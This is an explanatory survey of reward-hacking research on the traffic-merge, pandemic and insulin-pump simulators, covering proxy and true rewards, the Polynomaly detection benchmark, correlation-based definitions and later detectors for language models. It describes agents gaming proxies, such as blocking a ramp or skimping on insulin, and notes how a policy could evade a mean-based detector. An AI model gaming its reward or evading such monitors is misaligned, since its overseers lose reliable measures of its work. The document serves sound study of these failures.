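# Comparing reward-hacking mitigations on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators

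## The three simulators and their paired rewards

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a program earns a higher score while getting worse at the task its designers intended the score to measure. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The designers can specify what they want only through the reward, and for most real tasks nobody can specify that exactly.

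Researchers have reported reward hacking for years, often in games. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites a simulated game of hide-and-seek with no penalty for leaving the play area, in which the hiding agents learned to run away endlessly. The paper introduces harder tasks that are closer to decisions people face, each with a reward that an agent can exploit and a second reward that reveals the damage. Other researchers now use three of its simulators, which model highway traffic, an epidemic and a patient with diabetes, as a shared suite for testing remedies.

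### Reinforcement learning and the highway merge

The rule an agent follows is its policy. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in an observation and puts out probabilities for the possible actions, so that π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, the first of the later papers to reuse all three simulators, define the return of a policy π under a reward R as

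J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E is the average over the runs that the policy produces. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the factor 1 − γ turns the sum into a weighted average: a policy that earns 5 at every step has a return of 5. On the three simulators they set γ to 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

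This formula can use either of two rewards. The true reward represents what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the imperfect substitute that the agent trains on. Training increases J under the proxy reward, and reward hacking has set in when increasing it further lowers J under the true reward.

A highway merge shows how this can happen with a sensible-looking proxy. Cars on an on-ramp have to join a busy main road. A model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the policy sets the accelerations of a few. The designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed, which goes with short commutes in ordinary driving. When Pan and colleagues trained small networks on average speed, the controlled car merged and slowed the others slightly. With larger networks, it stopped on the ramp and never merged, which produced a higher average speed.

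Some made-up numbers show how stopping a merging car can raise the average speed. Suppose a merge slows all twenty cars to 25 metres per second, so the average is 25. If the merging car stops instead and the other nineteen continue at 30, the average rises to 28.5, even though the stopped car never finishes its commute. Cars on the main road greatly outnumber those on the ramp, so the people stuck on the ramp have little effect on the average.

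In a real city, the designer would know only that the average had risen. Designers use a proxy because the true objective is hard to state or measure, and for the same reason they cannot directly check whether a remedy worked. In the simulators both rewards are formulas, so an experimenter can hide the true reward during training and afterwards compute it on exactly the behaviour that training produced. Any remedy can then be compared with reference policies. On the traffic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues measured a true reward (in thousands, closer to zero being better) of −2.28 for a policy that imitates human driving, −57.38 for one trained on the proxy with no safeguard, and −0.93 for one trained directly on the true reward. An experimenter can also tune a remedy by looking at the true reward, which nobody could do outside a simulator.

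### What each simulator contains

The traffic task runs on Flow, a research tool that extends the traffic simulator SUMO. Its simulated human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation in which each driver goes as fast as possible and brakes when too close to the car in front. The policy receives only the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly ahead and behind. In the version in current use, the policy receives 50 numbers and outputs 10 at each step, over a horizon (the length of one run) of 300 steps (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*).

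The proxy and true rewards for traffic differ in only one term. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports that both include acceleration, with weight 1, and headway, the gap between cars, with weight 0.1. The third term, also with weight 1, is speed in the proxy and commute time in the true reward, and this difference is enough to produce a blocked ramp.

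In the pandemic task, the agent plays a government. Varun Kompella and colleagues published the simulator in 2020. It uses a modified SEIR model, in which people move from susceptible to exposed to infected to recovered, and takes its population and infection dynamics from Austin, Texas, data. Each day the agent receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and then raises, lowers or maintains restrictions, which have five stages. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that each observation contains 312 numbers and that the horizon is 192 steps, or a little over six months at one step a day.

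The pandemic proxy gives infections a weight of 10 and adds terms that favour lower stages of restriction (0.1) and smooth changes (0.01). It leaves out political cost, which Liu and colleagues list in the true reward with a weight of 10, the same as infections. Agents trained on the proxy impose restrictions early. In the 2022 experiments, the larger networks did so sooner than the smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But they restricted people who could see no sign of an outbreak, which may feed public unrest. This policy counts as reward hacking because the experimenters put political cost into the true reward. Many epidemiologists might prefer the policy, and readers who disagree with the experimenters about political cost will not consider it a hack.

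In the glucose task, the agent controls an insulin pump. The task extends a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. The simulated patient eats meals and wears a monitor that gives noisy readings of blood glucose. Every five minutes, the agent observes the last four hours of readings and doses (48 of each, 96 numbers in total) and sets the next dose as a number between 0 and 1. The horizon is 5,760 steps, or 20 days.

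Current work uses a version of the glucose simulator in which the proxy reward is the cost of treatment and the true reward is a standard measure of risk to the patient's health. The agent exploits the proxy by saving on insulin, which lets the patient's glucose drift out of the healthy range. Pan and colleagues had earlier used the risk measure as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward.

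### The nine pairs of 2022

The original study included a fourth environment and a second road layout that are not in the suite that grew out of it. The fourth environment was the Atari game Riverraid, in which the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies. The second road layout was a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. Across the four environments, Pan and colleagues set up nine pairs of proxy and true rewards and sorted the errors in the proxies into three kinds.

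Misweighting means that the proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights. For example, the true reward might combine commute time with acceleration, which stands for carbon emissions, while the proxy barely penalizes acceleration. In an ontological error, the proxy replaces the quantity that matters with a different one, such as using speed instead of commute time. In an error of scope, the proxy covers too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

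| Environment | Kind of error | What is wrong with the proxy | True reward fell? | Sharp transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too small a penalty on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
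| Pandemic | Misweighting | Too small a penalty on health costs | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ontological | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

The last two columns come from a sweep over network size. For each pair, Pan and colleagues trained policies on the proxy and scored them on the true reward, using networks whose parameter counts spanned two to four orders of magnitude. They used size as a stand-in for the agent's capability as an optimizer. In five of the nine pairs, the larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Ontological errors accounted for the most failures, with three out of four pairs affected compared with one out of four for misweighting, but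 nine cases are too few to support a general theory.

In four of those five pairs the loss came suddenly. The true reward held steady or changed slowly up to some network size, then dropped as the proxy jumped. The study calls this a "phase transition", a term from physics. The behaviour itself changes at the threshold, beyond which the car parks instead of merging. Extrapolating from small networks would have given no warning, and this worry led the study to propose a benchmark for detecting bad policies without access to the true reward. Glucose was the exception, since its true reward declined without a sharp break.

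Network size is a crude measure of capability, and the study also tried others. One was the precision of the traffic agent's actions, which were accelerations rounded to the nearest multiple of a step ε. Shrinking ε gave the agent finer control, but its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell. More random testing in the simulated population gave the pandemic agent a clearer view of the outbreak and had a similar but weaker effect.

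On Riverraid, with smooth movement underweighted, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one, yet the study classes that pair as not misaligned. A "no" in the table is therefore best read as meaning that no misalignment appeared when only the network's size increased.

The other Riverraid pair failed in a different way, because the true reward, the game's own score, rose with network size. The proxy rewarded a pacifist run, in which the plane survives as long as possible and shoots as little as possible. Larger networks did shoot less, but they also flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points. A few agents, however, found a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the clock keeps running.

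### What reuse changed

Laidlaw and colleagues reused three of the four environments and kept a single pair of rewards for each. The 2022 study held the proxies fixed and varied the agent to find out when hacking appears. The later papers instead fix the agent and vary the remedy, so they need a task on which hacking appears reliably. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then used much the same configuration to test correcting the proxy with preferences between pairs of runs, and Liu and colleagues did so to test training against the worst reward consistent with what the designer knows.

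| | Pan and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of rewards | Nine, over four environments | Three, one per simulator |
| Traffic | Four proxies, two road layouts | Speed for commute time, at the merge |
| Pandemic | Two proxies | Political cost missing from the proxy |
| Glucose | Proxy: health risk. True reward: treatment cost | Proxy: treatment cost. True reward: health risk |
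| Riverraid | Two proxies | Absent |
| Extra tasks | None | Tomato-watering gridworld; language-model task (not in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) |
| Training algorithm | PPO for traffic and pandemic, SAC for glucose, IMPALA for Riverraid | PPO |
| Policy network | Many sizes per pair | One design per simulator in Laidlaw and colleagues |
| Base policy | None in training | Imitations of a driver model, past lockdown strategies and an insulin controller |

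Riverraid was dropped because true reward did not fall for either of its pairs as the networks grew, leaving nothing for a mitigation to fix. The three remaining pairs all involve ontological errors, so the simulators no longer cover misweighting or scope errors.

One of the two additions is the tomato-watering gridworld, a toy environment that Jan Leike and colleagues devised in 2017. A robot moves around a grid and earns reward for watered plants. One square holds a sprinkler, and from there every tomato looks watered, so the robot earns proxy reward for standing on that square instead of watering. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rearranged the tomatoes to make the task harder. They list this gridworld among the environments of the 2022 study, but the fourth environment in that study was Riverraid.

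The other addition is a language-model task. Developers commonly tune a chatbot with a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to score answers. Laidlaw and colleagues used a reward model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward. The larger model is also a proxy, though a more robust one, and they found that enough optimization could hack it too. They therefore did not train a policy directly on it, although they did train policies on the true rewards in the other tasks.

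The change of training algorithm matters mostly for glucose. SAC (soft actor-critic) learns from a store of past experience and gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied. PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns from fresh runs of the current policy and limits how far each update can move it. Using PPO on all three simulators keeps differences between training algorithms out of the comparison between remedies. But the glucose agent in the later papers differs from the 2022 agent in both its training algorithm and its reward.

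The base policies were the biggest addition. A base policy is an acceptable but improvable policy that a remedy starts from or compares against, and many of the later remedies cannot run without one. Laidlaw and colleagues made theirs by behavioural cloning, training a network to copy recorded decisions. For traffic, they recorded the decisions of the Intelligent Driver Model. For the pandemic, they combined hand-written strategies with ones that real governments had followed. For glucose, they used a PID controller, which sets each dose from the current error in the glucose level, the accumulated error, and how fast the error is changing. On these three simulators, they also started training from the base policy instead of a random network.

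Two papers that use the same simulator may have different base policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to study cases where no good base policy exists, so in the traffic and glucose tasks they cloned theirs from only a handful of demonstrations. A mitigation that relies on its base policy will look worse in those tasks than in the setting of Laidlaw and colleagues, even though the simulator and rewards are the same.

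Laidlaw and colleagues write that they tuned the training settings for the reused suite mainly to make sure that the agent would optimize the proxy properly and that reward hacking would occur without a remedy. This is a reasonable way to test remedies, since a method cannot prevent hacking that would not have happened anyway, but it means the suite cannot be used to estimate how often reward hacking would arise on its own.

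### The reversed glucose task

The glucose row of the comparison table deserves a closer look, because the two versions ask for opposite things. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that optimizes only for the patient's health, using a measure of glycemic risk that medical researchers developed. That is their proxy. They then consider a patient with little money, who might prefer the treatment plan with the lowest expected cost. From that patient's point of view, they write, the true reward is expected cost, made up of hospital visits and insulin. They price an emergency visit for dangerously low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks reduced the risk of such episodes but used so much more insulin that their treatment cost more overall. (The combination is a little odd, since too much insulin is itself a cause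 of low blood sugar. Better timing of the doses could explain it.)

The 2022 paper is slightly inconsistent about which reward is the true one in the glucose task. Its summary table gives the objective as minimizing health risk, which on its own would make health the true reward. But the same row describes the error in the proxy as "risk in place of cost", which agrees with the discussion in the text. The appendix plots rewards against network size without giving the formulas, so it does not settle the question. The entry in the objective column looks like a slip, because the worked example with its prices makes sense only if cost is the true reward.

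For the glucose simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues state explicitly in their appendix on the environments that the true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk and that the proxy prioritizes the monetary cost of insulin. They say the same in their main text. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the same arrangement in their appendix, but include hospital visits as well as insulin in the cost. The 2022 true reward contains the same items, which suggests that it became the new proxy. Liu and colleagues also use expected patient cost as the proxy.

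The later version is easier to defend. Few people would say that the real purpose of an insulin pump is to save money, and an agent that makes a patient ill to cut costs is a plainer case of reward hacking than one that keeps a patient healthy at too high a price. But the agent exploits the 2022 version by giving too much insulin and the later one by giving too little. The 2022 finding that the true reward for glucose declines as networks grow, but without a sharp break, therefore does not carry over to the task used to compare the later mitigations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that they use the same environments and configurations as both earlier papers, apart from the gridworld. That cannot be true for glucose, because the two earlier papers define its rewards differently.

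This does not affect comparisons among the later remedies, because all three of the later papers treat health as the goal and cost as the proxy. It also does not affect the 2022 detection benchmark, because that covered only traffic and the pandemic.

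## Flagging hacked policies by their distance from a trusted one

Pan and colleagues proposed a detection benchmark called Polynomaly in response to sudden drops in true reward. A detector is a program that must label an unknown policy "acceptable" or "problematic" without seeing the true reward. It also receives a trusted policy, which people have verified as acceptable but which leaves room for improvement.

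Polynomaly covers traffic and the pandemic but not glucose. It has five subtasks, one for each of the four traffic proxies and one for the pandemic proxy that leaves out political cost. For each subtask, the researchers trained policies with networks of different sizes and estimated each policy's true reward by averaging several runs. One author then labelled each policy by comparing its true reward with the others', and the benchmark leaves out the policies this author found ambiguous. The researchers supplied a small or medium network as the trusted policy because smaller networks had earned reasonable true reward without hacking. In the subtask where speed replaces commute time, the trusted network has a single hidden layer of four units.

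### How a detector scores a policy

The paper's own detectors measure how differently the two policies would act in the same situations:

1. Run the unknown policy, 5 times in traffic or 32 times in the pandemic.
2. At every tenth step in traffic, or every step in the pandemic, take the state that the unknown policy has reached and compute both policies' action distributions there.
3. Compute the distance between the two distributions.
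4. Combine the distances into one anomaly score by taking either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

A traffic run lasts 270 steps and a pandemic run 200, so each score is based on about 135 comparisons in traffic and 6,400 in the pandemic. The trusted policy never controls these runs, so the detector computes that policy's action probabilities in states the policy might never have reached by itself, where a network's output may not mean much.

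For step 3, the paper uses two distances. Both compare the probabilities P(a) and Q(a) that the two policies give to each action a. The Jensen-Shannon divergence builds on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log( P(a) / Q(a) )

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

The KL divergence becomes infinite if P allows an action that Q rules out. Comparing each policy with the average M avoids this, and keeps the result between 0 and log 2, or about 0.69. The other distance is the Hellinger distance, which lies between 0 and 1:

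H(P, Q) = ½ Σ ( √P(a) − √Q(a) )²

The sums run over all possible actions, and integrals replace them in traffic, where the actions are accelerations. (The usual Hellinger distance is the square root of this formula. Taking the root would not change which of two steps has the larger gap, but it could change how policies rank after averaging.)

Suppose that on one day of the pandemic, the trusted policy assigns probabilities of 0.1 to raising restrictions, 0.8 to maintaining them and 0.1 to lowering them, while the unknown policy assigns 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two policies is then 0.31, and the Hellinger distance is 0.33.

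The choice between mean and range matters more than the choice of distance measure. Suppose the unknown policy differs from the trusted one by a Hellinger distance of about 0.33 on 10 days out of 200 and matches it exactly on the rest. Its mean distance is only 0.017, but its range is 0.33. A policy that differs by 0.03 every day has a higher mean and a range of zero. Ranking policies by the mean therefore makes slight, constant differences look more suspicious than brief, sharp ones, while ranking by the range does the opposite.

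### Scores on the five subtasks

The main measure of a detector is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and one that assigns scores at random averages 50%. AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks the policies, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold for flagging them.

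| Subtask | Problematic / acceptable policies | Pairs | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merge, misweighting | 7 / 3 | 21 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Traffic merge, scope | 9 / 7 | 63 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Traffic merge, speed for commute time | 7 / 16 | 112 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, misweighting | 9 / 3 | 27 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
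| Pandemic, no political cost | 6 / 7 | 42 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each of the three detectors scores below 60% on at least one subtask. The range of Hellinger distance does best on the pandemic, at 88.1%, but scores only 57.1% on the traffic proxy that measures speed near the merge. The mean Jensen-Shannon divergence does slightly worse than chance on the pandemic. The detectors average 68%, 72% and 73% over the five subtasks, so none is clearly the best. Picking the right detector for each subtask would give much better results, but that requires the labels a detector is supposed to supply.

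Two of the five subtasks match reward pairs in the suite that later researchers use. One rewards speed instead of commute time at the traffic merge, and the other omits political cost from the pandemic reward. On both, the mean distances do poorly and the range does better. A plausible reason in the pandemic case is that the hack, imposing restrictions early, may take only a few decisive days, which an average over 200 days would hide. This explanation fits the traffic hack less well, since a car parked on a ramp departs from normal driving for a long time. Pan and colleagues do not offer an explanation, and conclude only that different detectors suit different tasks and that better ones should be possible.

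The paper also reports the F-1 score, which needs a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged policies that are problematic, and recall is the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. F-1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The paper gives the highest F-1 that any threshold achieves, which is optimistic because choosing that threshold also requires knowing which policies are problematic.

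A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of problematic policies in the subtask. The last column below gives this detector's F-1 score, calculated from the benchmark's counts.

| Subtask | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merge, misweighting | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
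| Traffic merge, scope | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Traffic merge, speed for commute time | 0.583 | 0.646 | 0.842 | 0.467 |
| Traffic bottleneck, misweighting | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Pandemic, no political cost | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.923 | 0.632 |

Five of the fifteen scores are no better than flagging everything. On the misweighted merge, an F-1 of 0.824 sounds respectable, but all three detectors could have earned it by calling all ten policies problematic. (Two scores in the third row, 0.646 and 0.842, look like slips. No combination of hits and false alarms among 7 problematic and 16 acceptable policies produces them.)

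### Seventy-four policies and one labeller

Polynomaly contains 74 policies, 38 of them problematic. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one problematic and one acceptable policy, that the detector orders correctly. The pandemic subtask has 6 × 7 = 42 such pairs, so its score of 88.1% means that the detector ordered 37 correctly. One more or one fewer would change the score by 2.4 points. The misweighted merge has 21 pairs, so one pair changes its score by 4.8 points.

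A detector that ordered the 13 pandemic policies at random would get 37 or more pairs right about once in 90 attempts, so the 88.1% score is probably more than luck, though it is the best of three detectors tried. On the misweighted merge, random ordering would match or beat 81.0% about once in 11 attempts, so that score is only weak evidence that the detector works there.

Together, the range detector's two scores on the pandemic simulator show that its errors all involve one acceptable policy. An F-1 of 0.923 with six problematic policies is possible only if some threshold catches all six and raises one false alarm. All five misordered pairs must therefore include the same acceptable policy, which scored higher than five of the six problematic ones. If the author who labelled the policies had found that one ambiguous, the detector would have scored 100%.

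Leaving out ambiguous policies also makes the task easier than it would be in practice, where a detector would have to classify borderline cases. And because the labels are relative, a policy labeled "problematic" is not necessarily hacked. For one of the two misweighted traffic proxies, the true reward did not fall as networks grew, yet most policies in both misweighting subtasks are labeled "problematic" (7 of 10 in one and 9 of 12 in the other). Some of these policies may just drive badly, and a detector that flags them is useful but isn't necessarily detecting reward hacking.

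### Better policies are distant too

The detectors could flag an excellent policy as hacked. They measure how far a policy is from a trusted one, and a policy that improves on the trusted one also differs from it. Polynomaly's trusted policies are acceptable but not the best possible, so there is room for such improvement. A larger benchmark would not fix this weakness.

Evidence that this happens comes from small gridworlds, in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026). In each of four gridworlds, one of them a tomato-watering task, the experimenters trained a safe policy, a hacking policy that maximized the observed reward, and an "oracle" that maximized the true reward. They measured distance by occupancy, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state, and scored each policy by

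observed return − λ × distance from the safe policy

They then looked for a positive λ that would rank the oracle above both of the others. In many cases none existed. For instance, if the hack earns more observed reward than the oracle and is no further from the safe policy, the hack ranks higher for every positive λ. This tests a penalty, but the result also matters for alarms, because in that case an alarm based on the same distance would flag the oracle before the hack or along with it.

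Pan and colleagues suggest that a good detector could also prevent hacking, for example as a term in the training objective. But they warn that the policy would then be optimized against the detector, so the detector would have to be robust to that optimization. Their scores don't measure this robustness, because the 74 policies were trained without a detector. An agent could evade a detector based on the mean by copying the trusted policy nearly all the time and departing from it only at the few steps that matter.

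### Detectors since 2022

In the first version of their paper, from March 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues tested distance as a detector of hacked policies on all three simulators. They compared the KL divergence between action distributions with the KL divergence between occupancy measures. Occupancy divergence had an AUROC of 100% on traffic, 99% on glucose and 94% on the pandemic, compared with 98%, 79% and 82% for action divergence. The gap was largest on glucose, which fits the idea that slightly smaller doses can add up to a large change in the patient's condition.

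These scores are not comparable with Polynomaly's, although they look far better. Laidlaw and colleagues scored segments of training runs rather than the finished policies in the 2022 benchmark. Their hacks were also blatant, with true rewards far below the base policy's. And if training starts from the base policy, as in their later experiments, the policy moves away from it while learning to hack, so distance and hacking rise together. Polynomaly's policies differ in network size, so a detector has no such trend to use.

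No detector study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used the Polynomaly policies or the three simulators. Work on detection has moved to other tasks, and increasingly to language models.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) is the closest successor in ordinary reinforcement learning. It tests six detectors on 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and gridworlds. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and agreed closely, a large improvement on using a single labeller. On those episodes, the detectors together reached 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall, for an F1 of 0.80.

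But two of the six detectors compare the proxy reward with the true objective, which is not allowed in Polynomaly and which designers usually cannot do in practice. The detector most like Polynomaly's learns which sequences of three actions are normal and flags an episode whose sequences are too unusual. Shihab and colleagues had no expert labels for the other 13,091 episodes, so they counted an episode as hacking when at least three detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and report no accuracy figures for that set.

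*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps Polynomaly's central rule that the detector must not see the true reward. Rubric-based training uses a judge model to score a language model's answers against a list of criteria. The experimenters gave the judge hidden biases, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and tested whether detectors could find when the model began to exploit them. The test has only six training runs, and the reference onset, the step at which exploitation began, is not always known precisely. It lies between steps 91 and 95 in one run, but between steps 301 and 443 in another.

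*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent benchmark, tests detectors that need neither a trusted policy nor access to the policy being judged. It combines eleven public datasets and evaluates six language models as detectors on 5,021 transcripts from six of those datasets. Each detector reads a task and a response, sometimes with many steps of tool use, and estimates the probability of reward hacking. AUROC over the pooled transcripts ranged from 81.7% to 96.2%, and with thousands of examples, a single misordered pair no longer has a noticeable effect on it.

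Performance still varies a lot from task to task. The four strongest detectors tested on all six sources were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two sources made up of long tool-use transcripts, though Quan and colleagues note that these differ from the rest in several other ways. They also trained a small model as a detector on five sources at a time and tested it on the sixth. Training raised its AUROC by 24 points on one unseen source and lowered it by 14 on another.

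## Defining a hackable proxy by correlation

In Polynomaly, one researcher decided which true rewards were low enough to make a policy "problematic". Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition of reward hacking that could replace such judgements. The usual description, that optimizing the proxy makes the true reward fall, has two problems.

This description covers cases that nobody would call hacking. If a designer trains an agent on −R, the opposite of the true reward R, the true reward will fall, but the agent has not exploited anything because −R was never a reasonable proxy. The description also doesn't specify how low the true reward must go. A chatbot that over-optimizes its reward model may end up writing nonsense, which is clearly hacking. If it writes mediocre answers instead, it falls short of the best possible true reward, but so does nearly every trained policy. A definition therefore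 has to exclude absurd proxies and set a threshold for the true reward.

### Why the strict definition catches nearly every proxy

An earlier definition needs neither a test for good proxies nor a threshold, because it only compares pairs of policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards R₁ and R₂ hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

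J(π, R₁) < J(π′, R₁) and J(π, R₂) > J(π′, R₂)

Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a designer can optimize the proxy by any method and for any length of time without lowering the true reward.

One example is a cleaning robot that earns one point of true reward for each room it cleans: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot cleans a fixed set of rooms, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because switching from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic alone raises the robot's proxy reward from 0 to 1 and lowers its true reward from 2 to 1.

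Even the two-room proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, for an average true reward of 1.5 and a proxy reward of 0.5. Cleaning only the attic instead raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return.

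The proof relies on the fact that returns are linear in the occupancy measure:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

J(π, R) = Σ μ_π(s, a) R(s, a)

Here P is the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step t, and the second sum runs over all state-action pairs. Because of the linearity, policies with equal return lie on a flat surface in the space of occupancies, and the surfaces for different returns are parallel. If two rewards have surfaces that tilt differently, some small change to a policy will raise one return and lower the other. The only escape is for the surfaces to line up, and then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore describe an unhackable proxy as the true reward up to scaling. (This is very nearly right. A proxy can also differ from the true reward in ways that add the same amount to every policy's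 return.)

Limiting the agent to a smaller set of policies does not help much. The theorem still holds if the set contains only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies. According to a plain-language summary of the work, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, it also holds for policies sufficiently close to a given base policy. A finite set of policies always allows some nontrivial unhackable proxy, but according to the summary, that proxy may be only a slightly perturbed copy of the true reward, which is little use to a designer who doesn't know the true reward.

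Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It includes policies that training would almost never find, such as one where a dishwashing robot solves climate change. That policy has a high true reward and a low proxy reward, so its existence makes the dishwashing proxy hackable, though it poses little danger. They also point out that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. The label isn't much use for comparing mitigations because it fits almost every proxy.

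Laidlaw and colleagues also reject a definition, from research on robust decision-making, that requires the proxy and true rewards to differ by at most some constant in every state. In many realistic cases of hacking, the gap has no such limit. For instance, when a car blocks the on-ramp, commute times can grow indefinitely while average speed stays high.

### Correlation and a threshold

Laidlaw and colleagues solve both problems by referring to a base policy. They argue that a designer usually has some typical behaviour in mind and writes a proxy that tracks the goal under that behaviour. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk about the paper, Laidlaw (2025) adds that the proxy may instead be learned from data the behaviour produced. In either case, the base policy represents the conditions under which the proxy looked sensible.

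To state the definition, write R̃ for the proxy and standardize both rewards under the base policy:

X = ( R̃(s, a) − J(π_base, R̃) ) / σ_R̃

Y = ( R(s, a) − J(π_base, R) ) / σ_R

The σ terms are the standard deviations of the two rewards over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. (The paper's formula for them omits the square root, but its proof needs it.) The proxy is r-correlated if

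E_base[ X · Y ] = r, with r > 0

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation, with each state-action pair weighted by how often the base policy visits it. Any reward with a positive correlation counts as a proxy, even if the correlation is only 0.01. This excludes −R, which has a correlation of −1, and unrelated rewards, which have a correlation of 0.

Learned rewards can also be correlated proxies. If a reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's state-action pairs is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then the correlation r is at least 1 − ε. For example, an error of 10% of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9.

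The base policy also supplies the threshold. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for an r-correlated proxy satisfies

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

and the proxy is hackable if some policy that is optimal for it does this. The reasoning is practical: a designer whose trained policy is worse than the base policy might as well use the base policy.

This test is more lenient than the one Pan and colleagues used in 2022, which was whether the true reward fell as networks grew. On traffic, the base policy's true reward is −2.28 (in thousands). If small networks reached −1.0 and larger ones only −2.0, the drop would meet the 2022 test, but the larger networks would not be hacking under the new definition because they would still beat the base policy.

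The definition is too broad in that it requires only that the policy be optimized for the proxy, not that its proxy reward increase. If training fails and the policy drives badly by both measures, its true reward falls below the base policy's, so the definition counts the failure as hacking. Requiring the proxy reward to exceed the base policy's would fix this.

### The check on the simulators

To test the definition, Laidlaw and colleagues plotted the proxy reward against the true reward for state-action pairs from each base policy. The two rewards were positively correlated on all three simulators, the gridworld and the language-model task. They then trained a policy on each proxy with no safeguard and plotted the pairs it visited. Many of these pairs had a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the base policy was very unlikely to reach them. Every trained policy had a lower true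 return than its base policy.

| Simulator | True reward of the base policy | True reward after optimizing the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 ± 3.53 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 ± 6.86 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 ± 1.6 |

The figures after training are medians over five runs, with the standard deviation across runs. The drop is least clear-cut for the pandemic simulator, where it is still about 2.5 standard deviations.

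The check shows that the definition covers cases people already regarded as reward hacking, but it doesn't show that the definition excludes other cases, because hacking was expected in every task tested. The four reward pairs from 2022 whose true reward did not fall with network size would have been a useful test of this, but the later suite includes none of them.

### A disagreement about the highway merge

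Pan and colleagues measured correlations between proxy and true rewards to find out whether hacking arises only from obviously bad proxies. They found hacking even with strong positive correlations, but none in the most highly correlated pairs. Negatively correlated pairs showed the most hacking, and the only task with a negative correlation was the merge with average speed in place of commute time. Laidlaw and colleagues later found the opposite relationship on the merge task, where higher average speed went with shorter commutes.

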